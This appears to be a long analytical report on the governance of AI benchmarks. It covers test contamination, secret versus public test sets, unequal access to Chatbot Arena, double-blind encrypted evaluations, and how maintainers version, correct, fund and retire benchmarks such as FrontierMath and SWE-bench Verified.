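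Contamination of this kind can raise a score without improving the model. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, note that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite an earlier study that found strong evidence of leaked test data for roughly half of 31 models.

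Publishing test questions does not always visibly inflate scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several mental skills, has a public and a private set. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two sets correlated at about 0.97, and no model did clearly better on the public one. This is reassuring about those models, but it does not rule out contamination in later ones.

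Secret tasks are harder to train on but also harder to check. If RepairSet is public, Tern's rival can look for the ten faulty tests that lower its score. If Tern keeps the tasks secret, nobody outside can find the faults, while Tern's own engineers can still read everything. OpenAI had a similar advantage over its competitors with FrontierMath. An internal review also found errors in some of that benchmark's problems, according to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026). *Benchmarking is Broken*, which proposed PeerBench, also objects that the curator of a private benchmark alone controls access, updates and scoring.

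A benchmark can also be partly public. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) distinguishes between benchmarks that are fully public, publish questions without answers, give researchers access, or stay closed. If Tern published the broken programs but not its tests, the rival could count the Java tasks but could not see that a test was wrong. The rival could also write its own repairs and train on them.

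### Secret questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues propose a different compromise, in which a benchmark's content stays secret but its design is published. The content consists of the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design covers what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that its scores do measure it.

Truong and colleagues' argument for secrecy draws on economic models of people who work towards a target. In one model, an employer says it will judge performance using one of two sets of weights but does not reveal which, so a cautious employee spreads effort over all the tasks. Similarly, if Tern did not know whether Python or Java would count double, it would have a reason to improve at both. The result depends on the employee disliking risk and knowing more than the employer about which tasks come easily. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that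 other assumptions can favour openness.

They then compare five tests.

| Test | What it hides | What it publishes | Who holds the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college entrance exam | Questions in current use | Specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades | The College Board, which runs the exam |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Test images, often even after the evaluation | Protocols, error rates and detailed reports | NIST, a government body with no product in the test |
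| SEAL, a set of leaderboards | Questions and scoring thresholds | Broad task categories and general methods | Scale AI, which also sells training data |
| Chatbot Arena | No fixed questions, because users write new ones | The ranking method and part of the data | The operators, who share some conversations with developers |
| HELM, from Stanford | Almost nothing, apart from some medical items | Questions, answers, scores and scoring programs | Nobody, for most of the test |

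The proposal is modeled on the SAT, but the SAT's approach only partly works for AI. A student remembers a few questions at most, whereas a company that offers its model over the internet receives the full text of every question. NIST avoids this problem by having companies submit their face recognition programs, so the test images can stay at NIST, much as patients' data stayed in place in the DREAM challenges. Few AI companies would hand over their best models for testing.

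SEAL's situation is closest to that of a benchmark whose authors also build a tested system. Scale AI tries to exclude models that may have seen its questions, and it has planned outside reviews. But Truong and colleagues warn that the training data Scale AI sells may resemble its tests, which could give its customers an advantage. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing both the data and the tests. HELM lets outsiders check nearly everything, but this also makes its questions easy to train on. Truong and colleagues rate trust in HELM as high, though six of the seven authors are at Stanford, where HELM comes from.

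Publishing Tern's design would show that it has twice as many Python tasks as Java tasks. The rival could object to that choice, and a buyer who uses Java could allow for the imbalance. Publishing the design would not reveal the ten faulty tests, because a faulty test can still have a reasonable description.

The proposal is also unclear about whether scoring rules should be public. Truong and colleagues include them in the secret content but elsewhere call for public scoring criteria. An affiliated author should publish the rules. Otherwise, Tern's engineer could decide whether a partial repair earns half marks after seeing which systems would benefit.

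The organisers of a session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, went further in 2026 and argued for benchmarks that are never released, because a model cannot train on a test it has never seen. This holds only if the test also stays hidden from the model's maker while the model is taking it. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), which proposes a sealed exam for language models, adds that closed benchmarks do not stop a company from testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. Companies did this on Chatbot Arena even though its questions were always new.

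### Unequal access to Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. The scores use a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a model with score *a* should beat one with score *b* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)). A 100-point lead therefore means winning about 64% of votes between the two, and a 17-point lead about 52%.

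In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million such contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that developers could test several unreleased versions under false names, see the scores privately and publish only the version they preferred. Of the versions tested this way between January and March 2025, they traced 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten to Google and none to academic laboratories.

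Access to data was unequal too. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of contests, against 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Testing more versions also brings in more data. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a developer's share of the requests collected rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

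Arena data can help a developer fit a model to the test. Singh and colleagues trained one model on different mixtures of data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The model improved little on other kinds of task.

Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models are on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues disclose this, and explain that they began the study after noticing that users rarely saw one of their own models. They had a reason to find the leaderboard unfair. The leaderboard's operators also had a reputation to protect. Its paid evaluation service has since reached $100 million in annualised revenue, Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

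The operators, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They did not dispute the count of 27 versions, but they denied favouritism. They wrote that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January, more than OpenAI or xAI. They also pointed to a testing policy that had been public since March 2024. Yet they promised in the same reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions. A small laboratory could easily have read the old policy without realising that this was possible.

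Part of the argument about data comes from different definitions of "open" models. LMArena objected that open models had 40.9% of the contests, not 8.8%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, and Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately. Their two groups together come to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues disagree more with LMArena about how much private testing raises a score. They report their simulation's results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive.

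Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that error. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points, so by the best-of-N arithmetic, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points by chance. New votes after the release should remove most of this gain, as LMArena argues.

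Secret questions would not stop developers from gaining an advantage by picking the version that best suits Arena's voters. LMArena considers this a service because it believes a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the public gets the same model. In April 2025, however, LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a special version tuned to human preferences (statement quoted in Willison, 2025).

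### What the leaderboard has changed

The operators have since adopted some of the reforms that Singh and colleagues asked for. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models from June 2025. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing without an announcement, while the official list had only 47. On 18 September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the leaderboard began to mark a score as preliminary if the model had first competed anonymously. The mark stays until the model has collected enough votes after its release.

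Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also requires a developer that wants a score before releasing its model to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score until it can test that model.

Arena has not adopted the two strictest proposals from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time. Arena still lets developers test several versions, sends them the results privately and gives them conversations to help them improve their models. A preliminary mark shows that a score may change, but not how many other versions the developer tried.

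The data release policy seems to have weakened. The older version promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. The current version promises only portions of the data, though it still claims that anyone can audit the leaderboard.

### Whom each remedy requires readers to trust

There are several ways to limit contamination without relying entirely on an affiliated author. Each requires readers to trust somebody.

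| Remedy | Whom readers must trust | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A third party keeps a holdout set | The third party, and the tested companies not to store the questions | Mistakes in the hidden tasks |
| The author releases the tasks after a delay | The author, until the release | Errors that come to light after the scores have spread |
| The author replaces the tasks regularly | The author of each new set | A bias that all the sets share |
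| The author publishes a fingerprint of the hidden files | Nobody, on whether the files have changed | Whether the tasks are fair and who has read them |
| Both sides use an encrypted run | Mainly the chip maker and the cloud provider | The choice and quality of the tasks |

A holdout set is a check on an affiliated author only if she has never seen it. Tern's engineer could give 100 of her 300 tasks to a university, but she would still remember them. The university would have to write new tasks of the same kind.

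Delayed release works well with rotation. ArxivRoll, the system described in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025), keeps each set of questions secret until the models have been tested on it, then publishes the set and generates another for the next round. It also compares each model's results on public and private questions in the same subject. A much lower score on the private questions suggests contamination, though those questions may just be harder.

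PeerBench follows a similar cycle and adds fingerprints. If a file is very short, such as a single number, an outsider can work out its contents by computing the fingerprint of every likely number until one matches. Adding a long random string to the file, and revealing it later, prevents this.

Encrypted runs are the newest remedy. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that hid the questions from Google and the model from the testers. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, used questions that MLCommons had never given to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret questions.

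In the method Trask and colleagues describe, the test runs in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory. The chip holds a secret key from the factory, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of all the software in the enclave. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects, and only then sends in its model or its questions. The test starts after both sides have approved the code, and the results go to whichever side they agreed on.

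Each side may also want to hide some of its own code. The enclave allows this if the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, none of which can send data out. The tester can then be fairly sure that the model's code will not leak the questions, even without reading all of it.

The cloud provider and the chip maker would have to work together to break this protection. In the pilot, though, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on the software. Some of the model's code was proprietary, and outsiders could not inspect it or restrict it to approved operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Trask and colleagues set out these limits in their technical report, but Isaac and colleagues state without qualification in their announcement that Google cannot see the questions.

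Half of the report's 30 authors are at Google, and most of the others belong to organisations that took part. They describe the method but give no scores. Still, the pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial, which OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says used only public material. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated both trials. A run on another company's cloud, with all the code open to inspection or restricted to approved operations, would be more convincing. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

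Encrypting RepairSet would do little to reduce Tern's influence over it. Encryption could stop the rival from learning the tasks, but Tern would still have written them, and the rival couldn't see which of its repairs had failed because of a faulty test. Delayed release would work better here. Tern could publish its scoring rule and a fingerprint of the tasks before the test, a university could run both agents, and Tern could release everything a few weeks later. The rival could then look for its ten faulty tests, but buyers would already have seen the first ranking, and somebody would have to correct it.

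## How to correct a benchmark and keep its scores comparable

Whoever corrects a benchmark can change its ranking, even if every correction is right. Tern's engineer looked for faulty tests only among her own agent's failures, and correcting the nine tasks she found widened its lead over its rival from five points to eight. Deleting those tasks would have been no fairer, because the bias comes from checking only her own agent's failures. If the rival had passed all nine, Tern would have passed 210 of the remaining 291 tasks and the rival 186, a lead of 8.2 points.

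OpenAI searched this way when it examined 138 tasks that its own GPT-5.2 had repeatedly failed, and it found flaws in 59.4% of them, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026). Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the task, which could have hurt any company's model. But this search could not find tests that wrongly failed a competitor on tasks GPT-5.2 had passed. OpenAI used the audit to recommend a different benchmark, but a maintainer who repaired only those tasks might have tilted the corrected ranking toward GPT-5.2.

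### FrontierMath version 2

Maintainers can also badly underestimate the number of errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe. It counted 57% of problems as solved and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but held back new scores until people had checked the flags. It released version 2 on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), which covers the hardest problems, lists the changes.

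| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Left unchanged | 172 | 31 | 203 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch therefore changed or removed 147 problems, or 42%, about four times the share it had cautiously assumed. Flaws in the benchmark probably accounted for a good part of what models had seemed unable to solve. Only the 203 unchanged problems allow a strict comparison between the versions.

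Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar, though it does not quantify how similar. The rise suggests that most of the errors had caused the grader to reject correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on version 2, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, which is mildly reassuring because OpenAI funded the benchmark.

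The size of the rise is harder to explain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI consulting, reports that Google's AI co-mathematician, a system built for mathematics, scored 48% on version 1 of Tier 4 and about 76% on version 2. Epoch keeps two Tier 4 problems public and normally scores models on the rest, so these percentages correspond to 23 of 48 problems on version 1 and 31 of 41 on version 2.

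Removing seven problems explains only part of the rise. Even if the system had failed all seven, its 23 right answers would be 56% of the remaining 41. It must also have gained at least eight right answers on those 41 problems. Epoch corrected 12 problems in this tier, so the corrections could account for the rest of the rise only if the system gained on at least two thirds of them. Chance may have helped, or Google may have improved the system between the runs. A looser limit on computing cannot be the reason, because the version 1 run already had none of the usual limits.

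Scores on the unchanged problems would help to separate these causes. If a system also improved on those, something other than the corrections affected its scores. In Tier 4 the comparison would be imprecise, because a score near 50% on 31 problems has a standard error of about nine points. The standard error on all 203 problems would be about 3.5 points.

### What each version number should cover

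An unchanged problem can become easier if the maintainer changes the harness. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five small updates between November 2025 and January 2026. The first four changed the test conditions or the software that ran the test, and only the last concerned faulty problems.

The update of 13 November 2025 gave models ten times as many tokens, because more and more models were running out. Epoch changed the version number to 1.1.0 and reran a selection of recent, high-scoring models. A reader who compares one of those with an older model may therefore be comparing scores from different token budgets. Readers can tell this from the version number, but only if they look up what changed.

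Separate version numbers for the parts of a benchmark make the cause of a change easier to find. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe how this works for the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. It tests embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. The benchmark has four kinds of version:

- **Task version.** This changes when the maintainers alter how a task measures performance, for example by drawing the test sample in a new way.
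- **Dataset version.** This points to one exact revision of the data and changes when the maintainers fix wrong labels or remove duplicates.
- **Model version.** This identifies the exact files of a model, or the version of the online service that runs it.
- **Code version.** This identifies the release of the software that carries out the test.

Every result records the versions of the software, the data and the model. A result on RepairSet could similarly carry the label "tasks 2.0, data revision 14, harness 1.4.2, Tern agent 5.1". If Tern's score rose after an update, a reader could see whether the agent or the test had changed. For products that run on a company's own servers, readers have to trust the label, because the company can update the product without changing its name. Chung and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness for proprietary models.

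Changes to a benchmark's code deserve as much attention as changes to its questions. Some embedding models expect a short prefix, such as "query:", before each text. MTEB's software did not support this at first, and the BGE models scored well below what their developers had reported. After the maintainers added support for prefixes, they could reproduce the reported scores. The update helped only the models that use prefixes, even though no question or answer had changed.

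MTEB's code uses semantic versioning, in which the first part of the version number rises when an update breaks compatibility and the later parts rise for compatible additions and small fixes. Model makers complained that MTEB did not follow this convention strictly, and Chung and colleagues concede that some minor releases broke compatibility. Maintainers have to apply the convention consistently for users to tell from the version number whether an update is compatible.

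That rule has to specify which changes require a new version. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether machine learning can detect and locate faults in electricity grids, offers a helpful boundary. The benchmark's definition fixes the tasks, the division of the data, the measures and the rules on which samples count, but it does not include the results for the baseline methods. By that boundary, changing any fixed part would require a new version, while adding a better baseline would not.

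The rules for which samples count are easy to overlook. In its task of locating faults along a power line, *EvEMTBench* excludes faults on busbars, the junctions where lines meet, because they have no single position on a line. If a maintainer later included them, every score could change even if the recordings stayed the same.

Fixes should never alter a released version of a benchmark. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 13 public collections to build a test for detecting harmful add-ons to AI agents. They recorded the exact revision of each collection and put the selected items into one frozen table that every experiment starts from. If a collection's owner later corrects a label, scores on the existing table remain comparable, but the wrong label stays there until the maintainers release a new version.

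A maintainer could apply these principles as follows.

| Change | New version? | What to do with existing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a reference answer or a fault in the grader | Yes | Grade the saved answers again |
| Reword a question or change its files | Yes | Rerun the systems on that task |
| Change the time limit, token budget or tools | Yes | Rerun the systems on every task |
| Remove a task | Yes | Recalculate without it |
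| Upgrade the software that runs the test | Yes, with a small change in the number | Rerun a few systems to check for an effect |
| Add a system or a baseline to the results | No | Leave them alone |

Regrading saved answers is the best option where possible, since it costs little and adds no random variation. Epoch did this in January 2026 for a Tier 4 problem with a faulty grader. Another problem had an error in the question itself, so Epoch reran only that problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. The threshold saved money and applied equally to every company, but weaker models lost the chance to gain a point.

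### Linking two versions with anchor systems

Sometimes nobody can rerun an old system, because its maker has withdrawn it or the run would cost too much. The maintainer can then use anchor systems, which have run on both versions of the benchmark, to estimate the old system's score on the new version.

Suppose that one in ten tests in RepairSet's first version rejects every repair, and that the second version fixes them all. If these tests are spread evenly, an agent that can repair a share *p* of the programs scores 0.9*p* on version 1 and *p* on version 2. Three anchors would then give these results:

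| Anchor | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 27 | 30 | +3 |
| Average agent | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| Strong agent | 81 | 90 | +9 |

The strong agent gains most because it had the most correct repairs for the faulty tests to reject. A withdrawn agent scored 36 on version 1. Adding the average change of six points would give it 42, which is too high. A better link also takes account of how widely the scores spread:

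new score = *M*₂ + (*S*₂ / *S*₁) × (old score − *M*₁)

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the anchors' average scores on the two versions, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the standard deviations of those scores. For the withdrawn agent, the formula gives 60 + (30/27) × (36 − 54) = 40, which is correct.

Real anchors do not fall exactly on a line. On 300 tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and some of that error passes into the link. A maintainer should therefore use more than three anchors and choose them from across the range of scores. A system at the top of the range is a poor choice. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% on version 2 in September 2026. If it also scored 100% on a future version 3, its score would not show whether the new version was easier.

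The link fails if a correction helps some systems more than others. After the engineer's one-sided corrections, Tern's agent rises from 70 to 73 and the rival's agent stays at 65. The average change for these two anchors is 1.5 points, so a withdrawn agent that scored 60 would get an estimated score of 61.5. If the withdrawn agent writes repairs much as Tern's agent does, its real score might be about 63. If it works like the rival's agent, its score should stay at 60. The estimate is wrong in both cases, and a reader can't tell that from the average change alone.

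In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, each worth about 2.1 points. All the models it lists as having solved the corrected problems came from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 Pro solved both, so it could have gained up to 4.2 points, while models from other companies gained nothing. If a maintainer had used GPT-5.2 Pro as the only anchor, this could have inflated every older model's score by about four points. OpenAI's advantage here is not evidence of favouritism, because the strongest models are the most likely to solve a very hard problem once its error is fixed.

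To find such failures, a maintainer can leave out one anchor at a time, predict its new score from the others and compare the prediction with its actual new score. If the predictions are consistently too low for one company's systems and too high for everyone else's, the maintainer should not convert any of the old scores, but can keep them on record as version 1 scores.

### Limiting a maintainer who has a stake

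The most important rule for an affiliated maintainer is to choose where to look for errors without favouring any system. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) show one way to do this in *BioEVAL*, a benchmark that includes 380 multiple-choice questions on bioengineering, written by 22 research groups. After testing the models, the team selected 40 questions, some that the models answered most accurately and some that they answered least accurately. Experts from other groups reviewed the questions without knowing which were which.

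The experts flagged 21 of the 40 questions for revision or removal. Ye and colleagues removed those 21 from every model's results and recalculated the scores on the remaining 359. The audit included questions that models usually got right, so the experts could also find errors that had raised scores. They did not know which questions the models had failed, so they could not assume that a question was faulty because models had failed it. The audit did not cover the other 340 questions, which probably contain errors too, though perhaps at a lower rate.

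With only two agents to compare, Tern could look for wrong tests among the tasks on which the agents disagree. It would pick equal numbers that only its own agent failed and that only the rival's failed, then add a random sample of the rest. Someone outside the company should draw the sample, remove the agents' names and mix the tasks. Reviewers would use a written rule to decide whether each test was wrong, without learning which agent would gain. Tern's engineer should not be a reviewer, because she would recognise her own agent's repairs.

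When reviewers cannot agree, the maintainer should not cast the deciding vote. Wang and colleagues found 34 items that different sources had labelled both harmful and harmless. They left these out of the main benchmark instead of judging them again, and kept them for later checks. Excluding disputed items takes the decision away from an author with a stake in the result. It works less well if competitors can raise disputes, since a company could challenge every task it had failed.

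Outsiders also need to see what the maintainer changed. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's 3 September launch page for its Astra model. On one test, the score for a competing model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. The score for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% on the live page.

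OpenAI replied that it always verifies results and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. That is a fair answer about the draft, but the competitor's score changed after publication. Each change may have been a real correction, but readers can't tell without a dated log that gives the reason for each. They know about the changes only because a journalist saved the page.

Epoch's entry for January 2026 is a much better model because it gives the date, the kind of error, the method of correction and the models that solved each corrected problem. An affiliated maintainer should also record who reported the error, who judged it and which reports the reviewers rejected. If the log lists only accepted corrections, readers might not notice that the maintainer habitually rejects competitors' complaints.

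Competitors should therefore keep their right of reply after publication, and the benchmark's maintainers should give a reasoned answer to each error report by a fixed date. Competitors will mostly report the errors that hurt them, so their reports should add to the neutral sample, not replace it.

This right is hard to use on a secret benchmark. An affiliated maintainer could at least let each company inspect its own failed tasks under a confidentiality agreement, or let an outside reviewer inspect them for the company. The maintainer should also release corrections on dates set in advance. Otherwise Tern could fix the nine tests just before it launches a new agent and leave the rival's ten until later.

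Finally, the maintainer should publish the old and new scores together, along with the scores on the unchanged tasks. Suppose a neutral review finds all 19 faulty tests in RepairSet, and whenever a faulty test failed one agent, the other had passed that task.

| | Version 1 (300 tasks) | Version 2 (300 tasks) | Unchanged tasks (281) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern's agent | 70.0% | 73.0% | 71.2% |
| Rival's agent | 65.0% | 68.3% | 66.2% |
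| Tern's lead | 5.0 points | 4.7 points | 5.0 points |

Both scores rise by about three points and the lead barely changes. If Tern had corrected only its own nine tests, the first two columns would show a gain for Tern and none for the rival, and anyone could ask why. Readers could not detect the problem from the last column alone, because Tern's lead on the 291 tasks it had not changed would be 8.2 points, as with the deleted tasks.

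Clear version labels matter most when other people copy the scores. LLM Reference places GPT-5.5 Pro eleventh on FrontierMath's Tier 4 with 39.6%, just above Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 39.0%. But the GPT-5.5 Pro score dates from April 2026, before version 2 existed, while the Kimi K3 score comes from a July run on version 2. Scores rose so much between the versions that GPT-5.5 Pro would probably rank well above Kimi K3 if both were tested on the same version. A maintainer can reduce such mistakes by putting the version into the benchmark's name and the downloadable results, and by rerunning important older systems. Epoch's limited reruns in November 2025 suggest that even a careful maintainer will not always rerun every system.

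## Who maintains a benchmark, who pays, and when it should be retired

Someone has to regrade answers, rerun old systems and reply to competitors for as long as people use a benchmark. Daniel and colleagues hope that the benchmarks they propose for Latin America can be "built once, measured forever", with experts writing each test once and institutions rerunning it on every new system. The record of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test mentioned earlier, suggests this is too optimistic.

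### The work and what it costs

Tasks can stop working even if nobody edits them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, but Epoch AI runs only 484, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, for example because a test needs network access or because a project's old code conflicts with the packages the task specifies. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic later repaired the rest and used all 500. Leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch skips could change a score by 3.2 points at most. The real effect is probably much smaller, because systems in another test had solved 11 of them at least once.

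The software that runs the test also needs maintenance. Epoch's log lists four updates between 12 February and 6 March 2026. In the first, Epoch improved the harness, environments and token limits, then re-evaluated the most important models, whose scores rose considerably as a result. A later update fixed an error in how the harness counted reasoning tokens for Google's models.

Computing can be the cheaper part of this work. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents work well in teams, reports that 2,025 runs cost $326.04, or about 16 cents each. These runs used small, cheap models, so testing the strongest agents would cost more.

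Expert review takes far more labour. For SWE-bench Verified, three engineers checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks, for a total of 5,097 reviews before anyone published a score. OpenAI's 2026 audits of this benchmark and its successor added at least 2,258 more. If each review took half an hour, the total would be about 3,700 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

Some benchmarks make leaked tasks easy to replace. Each TeamBench task comes with a program that generates new versions with different values, names or bug locations. Kim and colleagues publish some versions and keep others for the leaderboard. They acknowledge that a model may still benefit from having seen the underlying problem, so new versions are not a full substitute for new tasks.

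### Who pays, and what the payer can influence

Money for maintaining a benchmark comes from four main sources. The table lists what each payer could do, which is easier to work out than how often payers do it.

| Source | How the payer could influence the benchmark | What would limit this |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's own budget | It could cut upkeep when its product starts to lose | A reserve that it pays to an outside host in advance |
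| A grant | The funder could choose the subject and stop paying once the project is no longer new | A grant that includes several years of upkeep |
| Submission fees | Companies that enter often become the best customers | One price for everyone and a limit on entries |
| Access fees | The maintainer may want to please those who can afford access | Uniform terms and no exclusive rights |

Epoch AI has combined a grant with an access fee. Schmidt Sciences, a charity, supported FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began with 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Anyone can give the problems to a model, but Epoch charges for its verifiers, the programs that check a proposed solution. Epoch's *FrontierMath* announcement explains that the problems take a lot of work to prepare and that every solution uses one up. Epoch removes a problem once its answer is public,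 because a model could then look the answer up. The fee makes buyers help pay for the problems they use up.

Epoch promises uniform access and gives nobody exclusive rights. If a verifier accepts a buyer's solution, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and all three share the right to publish it. If several buyers have equal terms, each should have less influence than OpenAI had over the original FrontierMath, whose problems OpenAI owned. But a fee is easier for a large company to pay than for a university, and if Epoch has only a few buyers, it could not easily afford to lose one.

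The duty to report also covers only successes, so a company could fail thousands of times without disclosing it. That matters less for Open Problems than for a leaderboard, because Epoch does not use it to give models comparable scores. An access fee would work badly for RepairSet, because Tern's rival would have to pay Tern to check its own results.

### SWE-bench Verified from 2024 to 2026

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each task gives a model a description of a real bug and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes its own fix without seeing the tests, and it passes only if every test succeeds. Many of those tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI hired engineers to find the sound tasks. The result was SWE-bench Verified, which the SWE-bench team describes as a collaboration with OpenAI.

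OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (13 August 2024) explains why the company wanted a better test. Skill at software engineering was a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to manage dangerous abilities. OpenAI had helped choose the tasks for a test of its own models, and it also used the results in its safety decisions. Other developers adopted the benchmark, and its scores became a standard part of model announcements.

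On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the small gain.

It therefore audited the 138 tasks mentioned in the previous section, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The news report cited there named a later model, GPT-5.2, instead. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they found. The reviewers judged 82 tasks to be flawed. In 49, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. In 26, they checked for something missing from the task description. For example, one task described a single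 fault in a mathematics program, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other seven flawed tasks had various problems.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination. It used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material over up to 15 turns per task. Each reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 was given the answers and could have leaked them in its prompts, so a judge model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected, so readers cannot estimate how many points contamination added to any score.

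OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, as a replacement. It had found some contamination there too, but less often and in milder forms. Less than five months later, it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which software flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30%.

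### Whether outside evidence supported the decision

The 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found flawed make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so that figure is a minimum, and the audit was a poor way to find tests that let incorrect fixes pass. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, which it called relatively low. Its page still gives that estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

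For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed AI-written repairs that had passed the tests. They would have rejected about half. This is independent evidence that a high score overstates how useful the repairs are, although the three projects supply only 95 of the 500 tasks, and a maintainer may reject a working repair because of its style. The finding does not confirm that OpenAI's 82 tasks are faulty.

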